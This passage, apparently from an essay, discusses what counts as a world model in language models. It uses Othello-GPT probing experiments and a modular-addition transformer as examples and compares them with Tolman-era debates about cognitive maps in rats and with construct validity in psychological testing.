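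A world model can also be *local*, meaning that it works only for some inputs. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that test whether a model's activations encode facts about a situation in a text, such as whether a chest is empty. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

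Beckmann and Queloz ask the more ambitious question of whether a model understands anything, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding. In *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the Claude model did with the bridge. In *state-of-the-world understanding*, it connects such concepts into facts and may update them as the world changes. In *principled understanding*, it has a compact procedure that produces the facts, so it no longer has to remember each one.

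Their main example of the third tier is a small transformer that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps round to 13. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to answer new ones almost perfectly. Researchers found that it represented numbers as angles and added them using trigonometry. At various points in training, they switched off either this mechanism or everything else to see how much the model relied on each.

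### Three verdicts on one Othello square

Suppose a linear probe reads from Othello-GPT's activations that square E6 holds a disc belonging to the opponent.

This meets Harding's information criterion. Nanda and colleagues' interventions are good evidence of use, because changing a disc's owner changed the legal moves the model predicted. They also partly check that the rest of the board stayed the same, since disturbing other squares would usually have produced wrong moves. The criterion of possible misrepresentation is probably met too, because the model can be made to treat E6 as its own disc when it isn't. But the researchers introduced that error. To explain one of the model's own mistakes, they would need to find a position where it predicts an illegal move, show that it represents E6 incorrectly, and correct E6 to see whether the prediction becomes legal.

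Only part of the result counts as learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. The information that E6 is occupied doesn't count, because it can be read off the list of moves. Information about who owns the disc does count, because ownership depends on which later moves turned the disc over. *How High Is 0.6?* found the strongest evidence for this part. Ownership also seems to be emergent, because many different boards allow the same next moves, so we generally can't work out who owns each disc from the legal moves.

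The definitions differ most clearly when a model encodes the square but doesn't use it, as seems to happen in the last two layers of Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would say that those layers contain a world model that isn't causal. On Harding's criteria, those layers don't represent the square for the purpose of predicting moves.

Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT in the second tier because it updates a whole board of connected facts. They consider the objection that something can be detected in a model's calculations without being one of its variables, as may be true of jet streams in a climate model. They reply that linear probes can easily extract the board from Othello-GPT, and that changing this internal board changes the model's moves. When they arranged the probes' directions on a plane, neighbouring squares also ended up close together, much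 as on the board.

This last piece of evidence is weaker than the others. Beckmann and Queloz didn't test whether the model uses the arrangement, and they acknowledge that the original Othello researchers found a fainter version of it with probes trained on random transformations of the moves.

Othello-GPT doesn't clearly reach the third tier. It seems to rely on many local rules, and nobody has shown that these all come from a compact procedure for turning over discs. Someone who uses "world model" only for a grasp of the game's rules can therefore accept every experiment on E6 and still deny that Othello-GPT has one.

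I think the separate results are more informative than any overall verdict. The owner of E6 is easy to extract from the model. This information goes beyond a simple summary of the moves and, in the middle layers, affects the model's predictions. Another probe can't settle whether this is a world model, because that depends on which definition we choose.

### Passing a test and having a map

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish defined a rat's expectation of food by the path it chose. This made their theory testable, but it also meant that a rat that ran towards the lamp counted as expecting food. By the same standard, Wilson and Wilson's participants who took another path would count as not knowing where the goal was, although they could point to it afterwards.

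Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Millière and Buckner give the example of stories that test whether a child can understand that someone else has a false belief. In 2023, Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well on these stories as nine-year-olds, but Ullman found that small changes to the stories made its performance much worse. GPT-3 is an old model, but the problem is more general. When we infer an ability from a child's answers, we rely on assumptions about how children solve such problems, and a language model may solve them differently.

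Internal tests can be just as misleading if we treat them as definitions of a world model. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard, a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a review is a world model. That is fine as a technical usage, but few people who argue about whether language models understand the world would accept one such neuron as proof that they do.

The opposite mistake is to define the idea of a map so loosely that no result counts against it. Delmore notes that O'Keefe and Nadel complained in 1978 that Tolman hadn't specified the properties of his maps in detail, and that Olton made a similar complaint a year later. If a rat takes a shortcut, we can say that it has a comprehensive map, and if it doesn't, that it has only a strip map. A defender of world models can explain failures just as easily, by saying that a probe failed because it tested for the wrong categories, that an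 intervention failed because the model has a second copy of the information, or that the model took a wrong turn because it lost track of its position on a good map.

Any of these explanations may be true. Nanda and colleagues were right that earlier linear probes had used the wrong categories, and they showed this by decoding the board with better ones. Such an explanation is acceptable if it predicts something new that could turn out to be false.

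If a map is a hypothetical construct, something real inside the learner, no single test can define it. But its defenders still have to state what it contains, because "the rat has a map" is too vague to test. A successor representation, a list of links, and a record of distances and directions could all reasonably be called maps, and experiments can distinguish them because they predict different responses to a blocked path.

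### What changes when the subject is a program?

Bennett warned that an animal may have travelled a supposedly new route when nobody was watching. With a small model, researchers can search the training data for the route, or remove the route and retrain the model. They also know exactly what the training rewarded, so they can check whether a world model is learned or emergent. A rat has an evolutionary history and has spent weeks in a cage before the experiment, and we can only guess what its brain has adapted to do.

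This advantage is smaller with large language models. Their training data are so extensive that they can easily include test questions, and simple searches for those questions miss paraphrases. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems that were not in its training data. Harding adds that such models are trained in several stages with different objectives and can learn new tasks from a prompt, so it isn't always clear which task a representation is supposed to serve.

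A second difference is that researchers can copy a model. A rat can be surprised by a blocked path only once, because it learns from the experience. The first test had already influenced Spence and Lippitt's rats when they took the second. Researchers can give a model with fixed weights the same detour a thousand times, changing one number each time. They can therefore compare the same model's behaviour with and without a change, whereas rat experiments usually have to compare groups.

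Researchers can easily test too many possibilities when decoding a network's activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that an activation contains so many numbers that some linear rule will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, even if the network never uses that fact. Researchers should therefore decide what they are looking for before they see the results.

Harding explains that copying activations from one text into another assumes that the copied activations represented the first text correctly. When Qin and colleagues replaced Beth with Eve, they had to assume that the model had represented Eve's family correctly. This assumption was reasonable because models that could do the task usually answered such questions correctly, but it would be much less safe in a study of a model's mistakes.

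The third difference is that a rat has to live in the place it represents, and it goes hungry if it is wrong about where the food is. A language model can predict text about Paris without having to get there, so it is less obvious what would make its map wrong. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which their makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world.

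Suppose most of the texts in a model's training data put a small town in the wrong county. A model that predicts those texts well will put it there too. If a probe finds the wrong county, we can't tell whether the model is representing the town incorrectly or the texts correctly. Harding avoids this problem by specifying the task in advance, and reports a proposal by Mollo and Millière that later training can give models tasks that involve the world. A model that books flights or controls a robot is closer to the rat's position, because its mistakes have consequences outside the text.

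Othello-GPT largely avoids the problem for a different reason. The list of moves fully determines a game of Othello, so there is little difference between correctly representing the moves and correctly representing the game. This makes Othello a very good place to look for a world model, but it also means that finding one there doesn't show that a language model's map of France represents France itself.
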